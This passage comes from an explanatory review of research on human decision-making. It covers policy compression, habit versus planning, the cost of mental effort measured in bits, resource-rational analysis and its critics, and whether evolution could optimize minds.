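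Despite these doubts, how people play the task depends on their surroundings. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) used the version with two starting screens whose buttons lead to the same places. For the first 125 trials, the starting screen usually stayed the same from one trial to the next for one group of students and usually switched for the other. Planning helps more when the screen switches. Both groups then played 125 trials in which it switched half of the time.

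The 71 students who had seen more alternation relied more on planning in this second part. On a scale from 0 (no planning) to 1 (only planning), their average weight was 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the other 69. They were also less inclined to repeat a choice regardless of reward. Nobody had told them about the alternation, so they must have learned this way of playing from experience. The difference in planning is moderate, and a more direct analysis of how often people stayed with or left a destination did not show it. Held and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that apparent model-free choices may come from inaccurate planning, but reply that people would still be learning when an accurate model is worth the effort.

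### Learning by repetition instead of value

If people don't store a value for each action, their slow improvement in simple learning tasks needs another explanation. Anne Collins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed seven data sets in which people learned by trial and error which key went with each picture. The best explanation combined working memory, which quickly stores the latest successful key for a few pictures, with a slower process that links each picture to the keys a person has pressed for it, without tracking how much reward those keys brought.

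The slow process can still help people learn. People use working memory to find the right key, then press it repeatedly, which strengthens the correct association. When there are too many pictures to remember, the slow process can also strengthen mistakes. Miller's habit system learns from a goal-directed one in much the same way.

Lai and Gershman compared compression with a model that paired working memory with a slow learner that tracked reward. Collins's result changes how to read this comparison, because a model built on it would be a stronger rival to compression. That model still wouldn't explain why people pressed keys that were common for other pictures, since it links each picture only to the responses made to that picture.

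Maria Eckstein and colleagues (2026) went further in questioning simple stored values. They replaced parts of a standard learning model with small neural networks and tested which changes better predicted human choices. The successful models needed several flexible memories of past events rather than one running estimate of reward for each option. A single count of past choices may also be too simple. People may lean towards an old response because they remember a particular run of choices, which a model that tracks only how often each option was chosen would represent as a general habit.

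Brain recordings offer more direct support for learning by repetition. Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound and measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rear part. The signal tracked the difference between the movement the mouse made and the movement predicted from the sound. Changing the signal experimentally altered the link between sound and movement, regardless of reward. The mice couldn't learn from this signal alone which movement was rewarded, but together with the better-known dopamine signal for unexpected reward, it stabilized responses that reward had already favoured.

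Miller's model needs a learning signal of this kind. The finding is compatible with Gershman and Lak's result that dopamine responses shrink when an action has a high information cost, meaning that it is common in the present situation but rare overall. Greenstreet's signal, by contrast, is large when a movement is unexpected for that sound.

### How much of the prediction holds

People tend to repeat responses they have made often, especially when they have little time. This tendency appears across different tasks and has a plausible basis in the brain. There is much less support for the claim that extra practice shifts control of people's actions from planning to habit. The laboratory evidence for that claim comes from Tricomi's study of 31 people, and three groups have tried and failed to reproduce the result.

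Minimum description length control and Miller's model could both still be right if routines form within the first session or need months to take over. Either way, most experiments, which last only a few days, are poorly timed to detect the change, and a theory that fits both possibilities is hard to test this way. Policy compression is consistent with the missing effect of extra days, but it can explain the sequence experiment only if it includes a default for each situation.

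A tendency to repeat old responses doesn't by itself show that the mind has a limited capacity for information. Repetition could produce the same tendency in a mind with unlimited capacity, as it does in Miller's model. The compression formula predicts more specifically that the logarithm of an action's past frequency has a weight of exactly 1 in the log odds. Wagner and colleagues estimated the weight on repetition instead of fixing it at 1, and used past frequency itself instead of its logarithm, so their results don't test this prediction.

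## Is mental effort the price of using information?

If using information takes mental effort, people should avoid tasks that require a lot of information unless the reward makes up for the effort, and they do. In the N-back task, for example, people see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the one N places earlier. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, report that people rate the task as more effortful as N rises and usually choose the easier version when they can. Some give up money or even accept physical pain to avoid the hardest levels. Higher pay makes people more willing to take on demanding tasks and improves their performance. Researchers agree much less about why people avoid thinking hard.

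### Choosing between two decks

Psychologists have long held that an animal will learn to choose whichever of two equally rewarding actions takes less work. Many assumed that this applied to thinking too, but Kool, McGuire and colleagues knew of no direct test. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010), they described one they had designed, the demand selection task, in which people choose repeatedly between an easier and a harder option.

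In the first experiment, 43 people made 500 choices each between two decks of cards on a screen. The card they picked showed a blue or purple number. If it was blue, they said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. The colour matched the previous card's 90% of the time in one deck but only 10% of the time in the other, where people had to keep switching between the two questions. The researchers didn't tell people about this difference. People chose the deck with fewer switches 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the other.

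Participants weren't choosing the easier deck to finish sooner, because the researchers had told them that the session would last an hour however fast they worked. Fear of mistakes doesn't explain the preference either, since the 14 people who made more mistakes on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. Participants also weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted, since the 12 who said they had noticed no difference between the decks chose the easier one 71% of the time.

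People also avoided other kinds of mental demand. In another experiment, 16 people checked two-digit subtractions, and 73% of the time they chose the kind that didn't require carrying a digit. People who took longest over the harder subtractions avoided them most (a correlation of 0.70), although they may have been slow because they had practised them less. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* found a similar preference among 811 people, who chose the easier option 65% of the time.

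Not everyone prefers the easier option. A few people in Kool's first two experiments seemed to favour the harder one, but probably because they liked a particular colour or position. When Kool and colleagues changed the look and position of the options several times during a session, nobody showed a strong preference for the harder one. However, *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* reports that people were roughly indifferent between two levels of demand when the researchers allowed for each person's skill, and some preferred the higher level. This may be partly because the two levels were close together.

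### Deciding how hard to try

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, treat effort as a decision about cognitive control, the processes that keep a person on a goal when habit or distraction pulls the other way. A control signal specifies what to do, such as naming the colour of the ink, and how strongly to enforce it. Its expected value is

EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) · Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

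The sum covers every possible outcome, such as a right or wrong answer. An outcome's value includes any later gains it makes possible. The cost rises with the strength of the signal, and the person picks the signal with the highest expected value.

Suppose someone earns 10 cents for correctly naming the ink color of the word RED printed in blue. Without any mental control, they usually read the word instead and are right 10% of the time. Moderate control makes them right 80% of the time but takes effort equivalent to losing 3 cents. Strong control makes them right 95% of the time but takes effort equivalent to losing 6 cents. After subtracting the effort, the three choices are worth 1, 5 and 3.5 cents on average, so moderate control is best. If the reward rises to 30 cents, they are worth 3, 21 and 22.5 cents, so the person should try harder.

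The formula also explains why pay sometimes has no effect. If a task is hopeless or already easy, a stronger signal wouldn't improve the odds, so there is no reason to make the extra effort. Otto and colleagues cite studies in which people responded less to incentives when extra effort was unlikely to earn more.

As Otto and colleagues point out, the theory assumes the cost rather than explaining it. Any cost that rises with the strength of the signal would give the same predictions, so evidence that people weigh effort against reward doesn't show that the effort comes from using information.

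### Effort as a departure from the default

In 2019 the neuroscientists Alexandre Zénon, Oleg Solopchuk and Giovanni Pezzulo proposed that mental effort comes from revising prior beliefs, including a sense of which response is likely, in light of what a person sees. They proposed that the effort is proportional to the KL divergence of the revised beliefs from the prior ones. Moskovitz and colleagues offered the same kind of penalty as one explanation of why their simulated agent avoided versions of the Stroop task with many conflicts.

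Kool's decks show why it matters which information the theory counts. "Yes" and "no" are right equally often in both decks, so always answering correctly has a policy complexity of 1 bit in either. A penalty on policy complexity therefore gives someone who always answers correctly no reason to prefer one deck over the other.

If revising beliefs takes effort, that can explain why people prefer the easier deck. Suppose a person thinks there is a 90% chance that the next card will ask the same question as the last one. Adjusting to a card that repeats the question then takes 0.15 bits of information, and adjusting to one that switches takes 3.3 bits. The easier deck, which switches questions on 10% of cards, takes 0.47 bits a card on average, while the harder deck, which switches on 90%, takes 3.0 bits.

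This works only while the person's expectations about the harder deck are wrong. Someone who learned that its cards usually switch would need only 0.47 bits a card there too. The preference should then fade with experience, but in Kool's second experiment it grew. Twenty-four people chose between two pictures of pool balls, each of which led to six letter problems. The rule for answering depended on a cue, A or B. One ball alternated the cues, as in ABABAB, and the other changed cue only once, as in AAABBB. After the first cue, a person who knew the two patterns could predict the rest. People showed no preference during the first five-minute run, but by the third they strongly preferred the ball with a single change, and they kept that preference until the end of the seventh. Overall, they chose that ball 64% of the time.

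The theory can explain this result only if the default can't learn a simple alternation in 35 minutes, or if there is an extra penalty for switching that doesn't depend on surprise.

### Four experiments on the price of a bit

Liu and colleagues measured the price through policy complexity, using tasks in which people learned which key to press for each picture. They started from reward per second and subtracted a mental cost from the reward, so a person should choose the policy complexity I that maximizes

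[V(I) − cost(I)] / [RT(I) + pause]

V(I) is the reward on the reward-complexity frontier, and RT(I) is the response time, which the researchers estimated for each person as a straight line. They then compared three versions of the mental cost:

- cost(I) = 0, so that only time matters
- cost(I) = θ₁I, a constant price per bit
- cost(I) = θ₁I + θ₂I², a quadratic cost, in which each further bit can cost more than the last

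With θ₁ = 0.1 and θ₂ = 0.2, for example, the first half bit costs 0.10 points and the second half bit costs 0.20.

In the first experiment, each of four pictures had its own best key, which earned a reward 75% of the time, compared with 25% for the other keys. The pause between trials lasted 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds, in three-minute blocks. Longer pauses should lead people to use more information. The second experiment used 2, 4 or 6 pictures with six keys, and the third used 2, 6 or 7 pictures with as many keys as pictures. With more pictures, the best policy requires more bits.

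The fourth experiment varied pay. The best key gave a prize 80% of the time. The prize was worth 2.5 cents in one block and 0.025 cents in the other, and every other result paid 0.024 cents. Each trial lasted exactly 1.5 seconds, so people gained nothing by responding faster.

As predicted, policy complexity was higher with longer pauses, more pictures and higher pay. People earned close to the maximum possible for the number of bits they used, but they used fewer bits than they needed to earn the most, even after the researchers allowed for time.

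The table shows how well each version predicts data left out of the fitting. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| What varied | People analysed | No mental cost | Constant price | Quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause between trials | 97 | −404 | 134 | 162 |
| 2, 4 or 6 pictures | 99 | −418 | −142 | −105 |
| 2, 6 or 7 pictures | 153 | −862 | −256 | −222 |
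| Pay | 119 | −520 | −276 | −149 |

Including mental effort in the model improves its score far more than letting the effort per bit rise. The quadratic version, in which it does rise, still scored best in every experiment, which fits Dean and Neligh's results. Liu and colleagues suggest a biological reason for the rise. A single synapse, the junction between two neurons, is noisy, so the brain sends the same signal through many of them, which uses more energy per bit.

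If each additional bit of information took more effort than the last, the mind's maximum capacity would be hard to find, because people could stop well short of it when the next bit wasn't worth the effort. Liu and colleagues call this a soft ceiling, but their participants didn't seem to have reached it, since they used more bits with seven pictures than with six.

Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024) also found the effect of pauses in *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects*, where two of the four pictures shared a key. With longer pauses, the 198 participants pressed the shared key less often for the pictures it didn't suit, as the compression formula predicts.

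### Was the shortfall a cost?

The researchers registered their predictions about pauses, pictures and pay in advance, but compared the cost functions afterwards. They also inferred the cost from people using fewer bits than the ideal, which could have happened for other reasons.

One possible explanation is that people hadn't fully learned the keys. Someone who doesn't know which key goes with a picture can't use the picture to choose a key, and the model would count the missing bits as bits the person chose to save. This is a particular problem in the third experiment, where training lasted the same time however many pictures there were, so people saw each picture less than a third as often when there were seven as when there were two. In the second experiment, they saw every picture 48 times in training and still fell short. Liu and colleagues themselves describe the cost as the burden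 of memorizing which key goes with which picture, and they want future studies to use tasks that rely less on memory.

The fourth experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of mental effort, since responding more slowly didn't reduce earnings as long as people answered within a second. But those who took longer lost half a cent, and Lai and Gershman had found that a one-second limit reduces policy complexity. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the deadline.

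The low-pay block is a more serious problem. Pressing the best key on all 100 trials earned less than a tenth of a cent more than always pressing a wrong one. If using information takes any noticeable effort, people should have ignored the pictures, but they didn't. To fit the model, Liu and colleagues assumed that people also valued being right, and set the value of a correct answer to 75% of its value in the high-pay block. They describe this as an ad hoc choice that gave good fits.

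People may well enjoy being right, or feel that they owe the experimenter an honest try. But the best key earned them about 2,500 times less extra money in the low-pay block, and the value assumed for these motives reduces this to a difference of a quarter. The quadratic cost also has its largest lead over the constant price in this experiment (127 points, compared with 28 to 37 in the others), so the strongest evidence for a rising price depends on a value the researchers set by hand. If people valued being right in the other experiments too, the prices estimated there would be too low.

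### Other places a cost could come from

Several theories explain why thinking takes effort without assuming that the effort depends on how much information is processed. They all predict that people will avoid hard tasks but accept them for more money, so experiments have to test the predictions on which they differ.

| Source of the cost | What only this account clearly predicts |
|---|---|
| Departing from prior expectations | A response costs less once the person expects it, even if the steps are the same |
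| Losing the chance to do something else | The same task costs more when a better alternative is available |
| Interference between tasks that share representations | Tasks cost more the more they overlap, even if they use equal amounts of information |
| Metabolic by-products of neural activity | The cost builds up over long work and falls with rest, even if the task stays the same |

One theory is that mental effort feels hard because of the opportunities people give up. If a person can use a mental resource for only one thing at a time, working on a tax return means losing the value of its next best use. This explains why work feels harder next to a phone full of messages, but not why a 3-back task feels harder than a 2-back. Otto and colleagues point out that daydreaming is worth the same whichever task a person is doing, so the two should feel equally hard. One could reply that the 3-back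 leaves less room for daydreaming, but then the theory could fit almost any result. Embrey, Mason and colleagues tested the theory's main predictions in *On-task errors drive effort avoidance more than opportunity costs* and found that people's mistakes mattered more than the opportunities they gave up. Mistakes can't be the whole explanation either, because some people in Kool's experiment preferred the deck on which they made more of them. Circumstances also seem to matter. *Too hard, too easy, or just right?* compared people in a laboratory with people online and concluded that preferences for effortful tasks depend on more than how much computation the tasks require.

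Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen observe that a brain learns faster if it reuses the same representations for different tasks. For example, someone who can already judge whether numbers are large can use the same representation of a number to judge whether it is even. But two tasks that share representations interfere with each other if a person attempts both at once, so the mind has to do them one at a time. On this view, limited capacity results from an efficient way of learning, and more bandwidth wouldn't remove it.

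This account fits Kool's decks well, since both questions are about the same numbers and have the same two answers. Otto and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people said what wage they would want for slightly different versions of the N-back task. Resisting distracting letters was one of the parts for which they wanted the most extra money.

Otto and colleagues report that people who could choose between two memory tasks preferred updating what they remembered often to holding the same items for longer. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that effort is the revision of beliefs, because updating requires new information, while keeping a belief unchanged has a KL divergence of zero. Interference theory predicts the preference, because holding the same items for longer blocks other uses of memory for longer. An information theory could add a term for the effort of keeping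 a memory from fading, but the KL divergence doesn't include one.

Compressing goals into a simple rule can help people learn even when interference between the goals is equal. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) had people learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. Instead of points, a right answer produced a "goal" image and a wrong answer a "nongoal" image, both shown at the start of the trial. People learned less well as the number of different goal images rose from one to four. Interference could explain this, so a second experiment with 51 people kept the number of goal images the same. In some blocks, one feature identified every goal (for instance, all of them were filled in), while in others people needed colour, shape and filling together. People chose the right key more often in the blocks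 with the simple rule.

The two kinds of block differed in the length of the rule, but half of the eight images were goals in both, so telling goals from nongoals perfectly takes 1 bit in each. The result therefore supports a limit on the bits needed to describe a rule, like the one Binz and colleagues used, more than a limit on policy complexity. People also made more mistakes in recognizing the goals when the rule was complicated, but the difference in learning remained after the researchers accounted for this. They measured how well people learned, not whether people avoided the longer rule, so the experiment doesn't show that people would give anything up to avoid it.

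Sustained neural activity uses energy and leaves by-products that the brain has to clear or recycle. If the feeling of effort tracks this build-up, the hundredth identical problem should feel harder than the first, and a break should restore the original level of effort. Neither would happen if each bit of information took a fixed amount of effort. The two ideas can be compatible, since Liu and colleagues explain the quadratic cost by the energy that synapses use. Otto and colleagues note that representations which make fine distinctions between situations seem to engage more neurons, which would link context-sensitive behaviour to greater metabolic demand. In that case, information would predict effort because it predicts how much work neurons do, and a task that used many neurons to transmit few bits would still feel hard.

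### Does each person have one price?

If people limit the information they use because they dislike mental effort, someone who dislikes it strongly should avoid demanding tasks of every kind. Devine, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence for a Generalized Construct of Cognitive Effort Avoidance*, gave 240 people four established tests of effort avoidance. On average, people avoided effort in all four, but strong avoidance in one test did not reliably predict strong avoidance in the others. In three of the four, avoidance was related mainly to how well the person performed the demanding task in that test.

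Devine and colleagues found that people's avoidance of effort follows their skill in each task. This rules out the simplest version of a single price, in which each person has a fixed dislike of effort that shows up everywhere. It doesn't rule out a single price per bit, because people may need different amounts of information for the same task. Suppose Mia and Leo would both pay 2 cents to avoid using one bit. Mia is better at a memory task, so she needs 1 bit for it and 3 bits for mental arithmetic. Leo is better at arithmetic, so he needs 3 bits for the memory task and 1 bit for the arithmetic. Mia will pay 2 cents to avoid the memory task and 6 cents to avoid the arithmetic, while Leo will pay 6 and 2. Each will pay more to avoid the task they are worse at, although their price per bit is the same.

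But this defence fits any pattern of results unless someone measures the bits separately. More skilled people also don't always avoid demanding tasks less. In the study of 811 people, those with higher IQs avoided the demanding option slightly more (a correlation of 0.21), though they would presumably find it easier.

Liu and colleagues' four experiments can't show whether using information has a common price across tasks, because each experiment had different participants. Lai and Gershman found that people who used more bits in one task tended to use more in others, but all of their tasks involved learning which key to press for each picture. To test for a common price, researchers would have to estimate each person's cost curve in one kind of task, measure how many bits that person needs in a very different task, and use both to predict how much money the person would give up to avoid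 the second task.

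## Is mutual information the right measure, and could evidence refute the theory?

The rate at which a person trades reward for bits can carry over from one task to another only if the number of bits determines how hard a task is. Suppose a screen shows a random string of 20 binary digits, and a person responds by pressing one of two keys. In one game, the right key depends on the first digit. In another, it depends on the string's parity, which is whether the number of ones is even or odd. Each key is right for half of all strings, so perfect play has a policy complexity of 1 bit in both games.

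A person can read the first digit at a glance, but finding the parity requires checking all 20 digits, because changing any one of them changes the right answer. Someone who skips a single digit can do no better than guess. Yet the policy compression formula gives the same prediction for both games. When two keys are right equally often, it puts the odds of a correct press at exp(β) to 1, so someone who loses half a point per bit should be right 80% of the time in either game.

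A limit on memory or on the length of the rule wouldn't explain the difference either. A person can find the parity by remembering only "even so far" or "odd so far" and updating it with each digit, and each rule fits in a short sentence. The games differ in the number of steps, roughly 20 for parity and 1 for the other.

One could keep the information measure by counting the bits a person takes in instead of the bits that affect which key they press. Reading 20 random binary digits would then count as 20 bits, and reading one would count as 1. But researchers would need to know what the person looked at, and much of the appeal of policy complexity is that they can calculate it from choices alone.

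In 2020, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Lieder and Griffiths's case for resource-rational analysis, along with commentaries. In one, Bates, Sims and Jacobs proposed that theorists should express every mental limit as a channel capacity. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) replied in *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level* that capacity suits limits on what a mind can represent, but that other limits concern how much computing it can do with a representation. The parity game supports their reply, because the player can see the whole string and the difficulty is in combining the digits.

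### Counting steps of thought

Planning a route also takes work that the final choice doesn't reveal. In 2022 a group including Krueger and Callaway, who had earlier studied gambles whose payoffs stayed hidden until clicked, extended the method to planning. The player moves a spider three steps across a web. Each circle it lands on gives −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, all equally likely. The player can click on a circle to see its points in advance, but must wait three seconds after each click. There are eight routes, so the choice of route can carry at most 3 bits of information, however many of the 16 circles the player uncovers.

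The best strategy maximizes

average points from the chosen route − λ × number of circles uncovered

where λ is the cost of a click in points. Uncovering one of the circles next to the spider improves the choice by 3.75 points on average, because the player can take that branch if the circle turns out to be worth 5 or 10 and another branch if it doesn't. If a click costs more than that, the player should move without looking. If it costs less, the best next click depends on what the earlier ones revealed.

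The 95 people in the first experiment mostly searched as the model did. They clicked along the route that looked best so far 82% of the time, compared with 52% for random clicking. They earned 4.9 points more per round than random clicking would have, and 0.9 fewer than the best strategy with the same number of clicks. Like the model, they tended to stop when one route had a clear lead over the next best, though the size of the lead influenced them less than it should have.

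The researchers then changed where the large gains and losses lay. When these could occur only on the first circle of each path, the best strategy was to compare all the first circles, and when they could occur only on the last, it was to follow one path to its end before trying another. People shifted their clicking in the same way. A third experiment let them click on any circle from the start, and when the large rewards lay at the ends of the paths, they looked there first.

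In the third experiment, the model also underestimated how often people search forwards. When all the circles had the same range of rewards, starting near the spider often had no advantage under the model, but people did so anyway. They uncovered circles in the order the spider would reach them 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the model. People also preferred to search forwards when they planned a road trip and typed in city names to see hotel prices. In that task, the model predicted people's searches better than its rivals only after the researchers added this preference.

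They suggest that people find it harder to work out what leads to a place than what follows from it. That may be true, but it adds a cost that the original theory didn't include. Here too, clicks may not correspond to steps of thought, because the experimenters imposed the delay.

*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* applies the same reasoning to subgoals, such as heading for a bridge before working out the rest of a journey. In its model, people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed to plan each action. Some earlier theories instead treat subgoals as a way to compress good behaviour. The model predicted people's subgoals well in a large experiment.

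### Counting the details in a mental map

A person can also save work by planning with a simpler picture of the problem. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, studied this with mazes. The player guides a dot to a goal past seven blue obstacles, all in full view. The researchers suppose that the player picks some of the obstacles, plans as if the others weren't there, and then follows the plan in the real maze. The value of a simplified map c is

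value(c) = result of following the plan made with c − number of obstacles in c

Each move subtracts one point from a map's value, and so does each obstacle the map includes. A map with two of the seven obstacles leads to a plan that reaches the goal in 14 moves, so its value is −16. A map with all seven also gives a 14-move route, but its value is −21. A map with only one obstacle gives a plan that keeps bumping into another and takes 22 moves, so its value is −23. The first map is the best of the three because it includes only the obstacles that matter for the route.

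A limit on policy complexity gives no reason to simplify here. Someone who studies all seven obstacles and someone who studies two can take the same routes, so their policies are equally complex. Only their memories would differ, so the researchers tested those. In the first experiment, 161 people went through 12 mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ratings were higher for obstacles the model included in its map.

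People may not know what they were aware of, so another experiment used a stricter test based on memory. The obstacles in a maze disappeared once the player moved. Afterwards, 78 people saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. Some of the maze's obstacles mattered for planning even though they were far from the best route. People remembered obstacles better when the model included them.

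They might have remembered these obstacles just from looking at the maze or moving through it. To check, Ho and colleagues had 88 other people look at the same patterns for as long as the original players had, but without planning, and had 80 more follow a trail of crumbs along an original player's path. The model still helped to explain the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for these two groups. It also did well against ten other predictors, including distance from the route and the traces that an ordinary search through possible moves would leave. In each of nine sets of measurements, leaving out the model worsened the fit more than leaving out any other predictor, or all but one.

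The study is also a good test because the researchers fixed two values before collecting the data for their main predictions. They set the effort of considering an obstacle equal to one move, and they set the amount of randomness in people's choices. Nobody had measured that effort, though, and the main prediction needs only a rough figure for it, since a plan that overlooks a crucial obstacle fails badly.

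Ho and colleagues leave open how people find the best map. They found it by having a computer plan with every possible subset of the obstacles, which for seven obstacles means 128 maps. One of these is the full map, so a person who simplified this way would do more work than one who never simplified.

### Is any behaviour optimal under some cost?

A theorist who can choose whether to measure costs in bits, clicks or obstacles can explain a great deal, and critics suspect that this freedom allows the theory to explain any behaviour. They are right if nothing restricts the choice of costs. Any behaviour is optimal if it has a cost of zero and every alternative has a cost greater than any possible reward. For example, always pressing the wrong key is optimal if the cost of pressing the right key is greater than the reward for pressing it.

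Evidence can refute the theory when it specifies a definite cost of information. Dean and Neligh's experiment with red balls refuted the assumption that this cost is proportional to mutual information. Even the broader claim that people respond optimally to some cost of information is testable. Caplin and Dean derived conditions that it implies, and a minority of Dean and Neligh's participants violated them. The theory becomes hard to refute if researchers respond to a failed prediction only by choosing a new cost.

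The recommended procedure for resource-rational analysis allows this. If the strategy that is best under the assumed limits doesn't match people's behaviour, the researcher revises the limits or the description of the problem and starts again. Lieder and Griffiths say the cycle can end when the predictions are accurate enough or the assumptions are realistic enough.

The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev objected in a commentary that this procedure can't show that people are resource-rational. He argued that assuming people use their limited resources well can help researchers find hypotheses, even if the claim that they do so is false. Few people run a kilometre at exactly the best pace, but a researcher who wants to explain their pace should still find out how quickly muscles tire. A good fit doesn't support the claim if the researcher adjusted the limits until the behaviour looked optimal.

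Lieder and Griffiths accepted the distinction. They wrote that their successes show only that the assumption is useful, and that people are not perfectly resource-rational. They also conceded that poor performance could come from a limit, a poor strategy, or both, and that assuming optimality lets a researcher choose between these explanations. People's choices alone do not settle the question, but more detailed data can help. The method in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* records clicks made during planning, because many ways of planning lead to the same final decision.

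Davis and Marcus argued that capacity explains little about which tasks people find hard, because people forget things that a brain of human size could easily store. Lieder and Griffiths replied that human memory may suit the problems that mattered in evolution, such as finding one's way and dealing with other people, at the expense of tasks like memorizing ten-digit numbers. They added that a good mechanism has to work well only on average over a lifetime of situations, so a few errors don't refute the theory.

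This reply is logically correct, but it makes the theory much harder to test. An experimenter sees only a few situations, and nobody has a list of the others with their frequencies. Szollosi and Newell similarly complained in their commentary that the model can account for almost anything if theorists may explain any failure as a strategy that evolved for some other environment. They also doubted that a researcher can specify the problem in advance, because people invent new ways of seeing a problem as they go. Lieder and Griffiths answered that this ability is itself a mental resource, which the theory could study. Ho's maze experiments did study it, but the researchers decided in advance which simplified maps were possible.

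Lieder and Griffiths are firmer about the limits themselves, requiring theorists to have evidence for an assumed limit or to test it. This rules out the imaginary mind that gives up two points to press the right key, as long as the limit is tested on different data from those that suggested it.

### Can evolution do the optimizing?

Lieder and Griffiths, like Binz and colleagues, propose that people "never have to directly solve" the problem of finding the best strategy, because evolution, development and learning have mostly solved it for them. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) ask whether evolution could have solved it. Their earlier proof concerned toolboxes of heuristics, and the 2020 proof also covers resource-rational minds.

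They begin by defining the task that evolution faces. There is a set S of situations, a set of actions, and a score m between 0 and 1 for how good an action is in a situation. A mind C perceives a situation s as p(s) and chooses the action C(p(s)). Each possible mind has a running cost. Evolution must find a mind for which

Σ m(C(p(s)), s) / |S| ≥ v and cost(C) ≤ d

where |S| is the number of situations, v is the lowest acceptable average score, and d is the highest acceptable cost.

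Rich and colleagues show that adapting a mind is hard by translating a known hard problem into it. Suppose a host has 30 guests and a list of 100 trios who would enjoy sitting together, and wants to choose ten trios that seat every guest exactly once. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten trios from the list. Computer scientists call this problem exact cover by 3-sets, and it is NP-hard. Rich and colleagues prove that any such problem can be quickly turned into one about adapting a mind, where a good enough mind exists exactly when a seating plan does. A fast general method for adapting minds would therefore also solve the seating problem quickly, and no such method exists unless P equals NP.

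The proof also applies to minds made of many specialized modules, but not to the all-knowing maximizer of economic theory. Evolution would need to supply the maximizer with only a short general program that tries every action and picks the best, but running that program would take far too much computation. A mind that decides quickly is harder to adapt than one that decides slowly, because more of the work has to be done during adaptation instead of during each decision.

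Evolution works by random variation and selection, without a goal. Rich and colleagues reply that random search is still a kind of computation, and that it can't reliably solve problems that ordinary efficient methods can't. Adding cultural evolution makes no difference, for the same reason.

Rich and colleagues even assume that the creature perceives its surroundings without effort, which makes the problem evolution has to solve easier than it really is. As in their earlier proof, accepting a less than optimal solution does not remove the difficulty. The best reply is that real environments may be easier than the hardest ones. Rich and colleagues agree that the world may be "friendly" in this way, but the appeal to evolution is not yet an explanation, because no one has identified what makes the world friendly.

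A defender can also argue that evolution might supply general abilities and each person might then learn when to use them. Rich and colleagues consider this more plausible than a mind fully formed by evolution. But the learning has to be efficient too. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) says that finding the best way to think takes so much computation that one of the founders of rational metareasoning, the study of how to decide what to think about, eventually gave up on it.

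Policy compression avoids part of the difficulty, because the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm steadily approaches the best policy without searching through every possible policy. But the algorithm still needs the full table of rewards, and the game with 20 binary digits has more than a million situations, a number that doubles with each extra digit.

This affects the claim that human heuristics are near the optimum, but not resource rationality as a method, because a researcher has to find the best strategy only for the task in the experiment. Adolfi, van de Braak and Woensdregt (2024) argue in *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* that scientists can reject or amend a theory before collecting any data if it requires impossible computations. By that standard, anyone who makes the claim about heuristics needs to explain how they came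 to be near the optimum.

### What people do and what they ought to do

A person who makes the best use of a limited mind may seem to be deciding as they should. Icard puts this more carefully by treating judgments of rationality as conditional. Given a standard for how well things go for the agent, and given the agent's limits, a particular way of deciding is the best the agent can do. This conclusion usually follows mathematically from the standard and the limits, so only those two assumptions are open to dispute.

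Success can be defined in many ways. In an experiment, it is the number of points, because the psychologist chose that measure. In biology, it may be the number of offspring. It could also be pleasure, whatever the person prefers, or what is actually good. A craving for sugar might be close to optimal for our ancestors' survival, but that gives nobody a reason to eat more of it. So a finding that people behave optimally is a guide to how they should decide only if they share the goal in the formula.

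Icard appeals to the principle that "ought" implies "can", so it makes no sense to tell people they should have computed something they couldn't. This argument works well for a fixed capacity, but less well when the theory weighs the effort of processing information against reward. A doctor might prescribe the usual treatment because tailoring it takes effort. If the doctor can't take in more about each patient, the usual treatment may be the best available. If the doctor could but finds it tiresome, the prescription is still optimal under the formula, as long as the doctor's dislike of effort outweighs their concern for the patient's health. Few patients would agree that the doctor ought to decide this way. Choices in a single task can't distinguish a fixed capacity from a dislike of effort, so they can't show whether the doctor has an excuse.

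A person may also be able to remove a limit. Guessing whether a long binary string has an odd or even number of 1s may be the best policy for someone with one second and no pen, but poor advice for someone who could take a minute and cross off the 1s in pairs.

Lieder and Griffiths say that resource rationality gets its authority as a standard from expected utility theory, since a resource-rational mind gets as much utility as its limits allow. But they say they aren't offering a new standard for judging people, and that anyone who does judge people by resource rationality should take account of each person's own goals, limits and surroundings.

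*Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* uses the theory's standard to work out which planning heuristics are worth teaching. Teaching them makes sense only if the claim that people already use the best strategies is at least partly false.

Researchers can use the model to predict people's choices or to judge how good those choices are, and the two uses can conflict. If a researcher counts a match between people and the model as evidence that people are resource-rational, and a mismatch as evidence that people make mistakes, no result counts against the model. The researcher therefore has to choose between the two uses before the experiment.

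### Fixing the cost in advance

Researchers can test the theory's predictions by measuring the cost per bit in one task and using the same figure in another. Suppose a person's choices in the task with three pictures and two keys imply a cost of half a point per bit. With no further adjustment, the formula gives the same person an accuracy of 80% in both games with binary digits when the prize is one point. If they name the first digit correctly almost every time but do much worse on parity, a constant cost per bit is wrong, at least for tasks as different as these.

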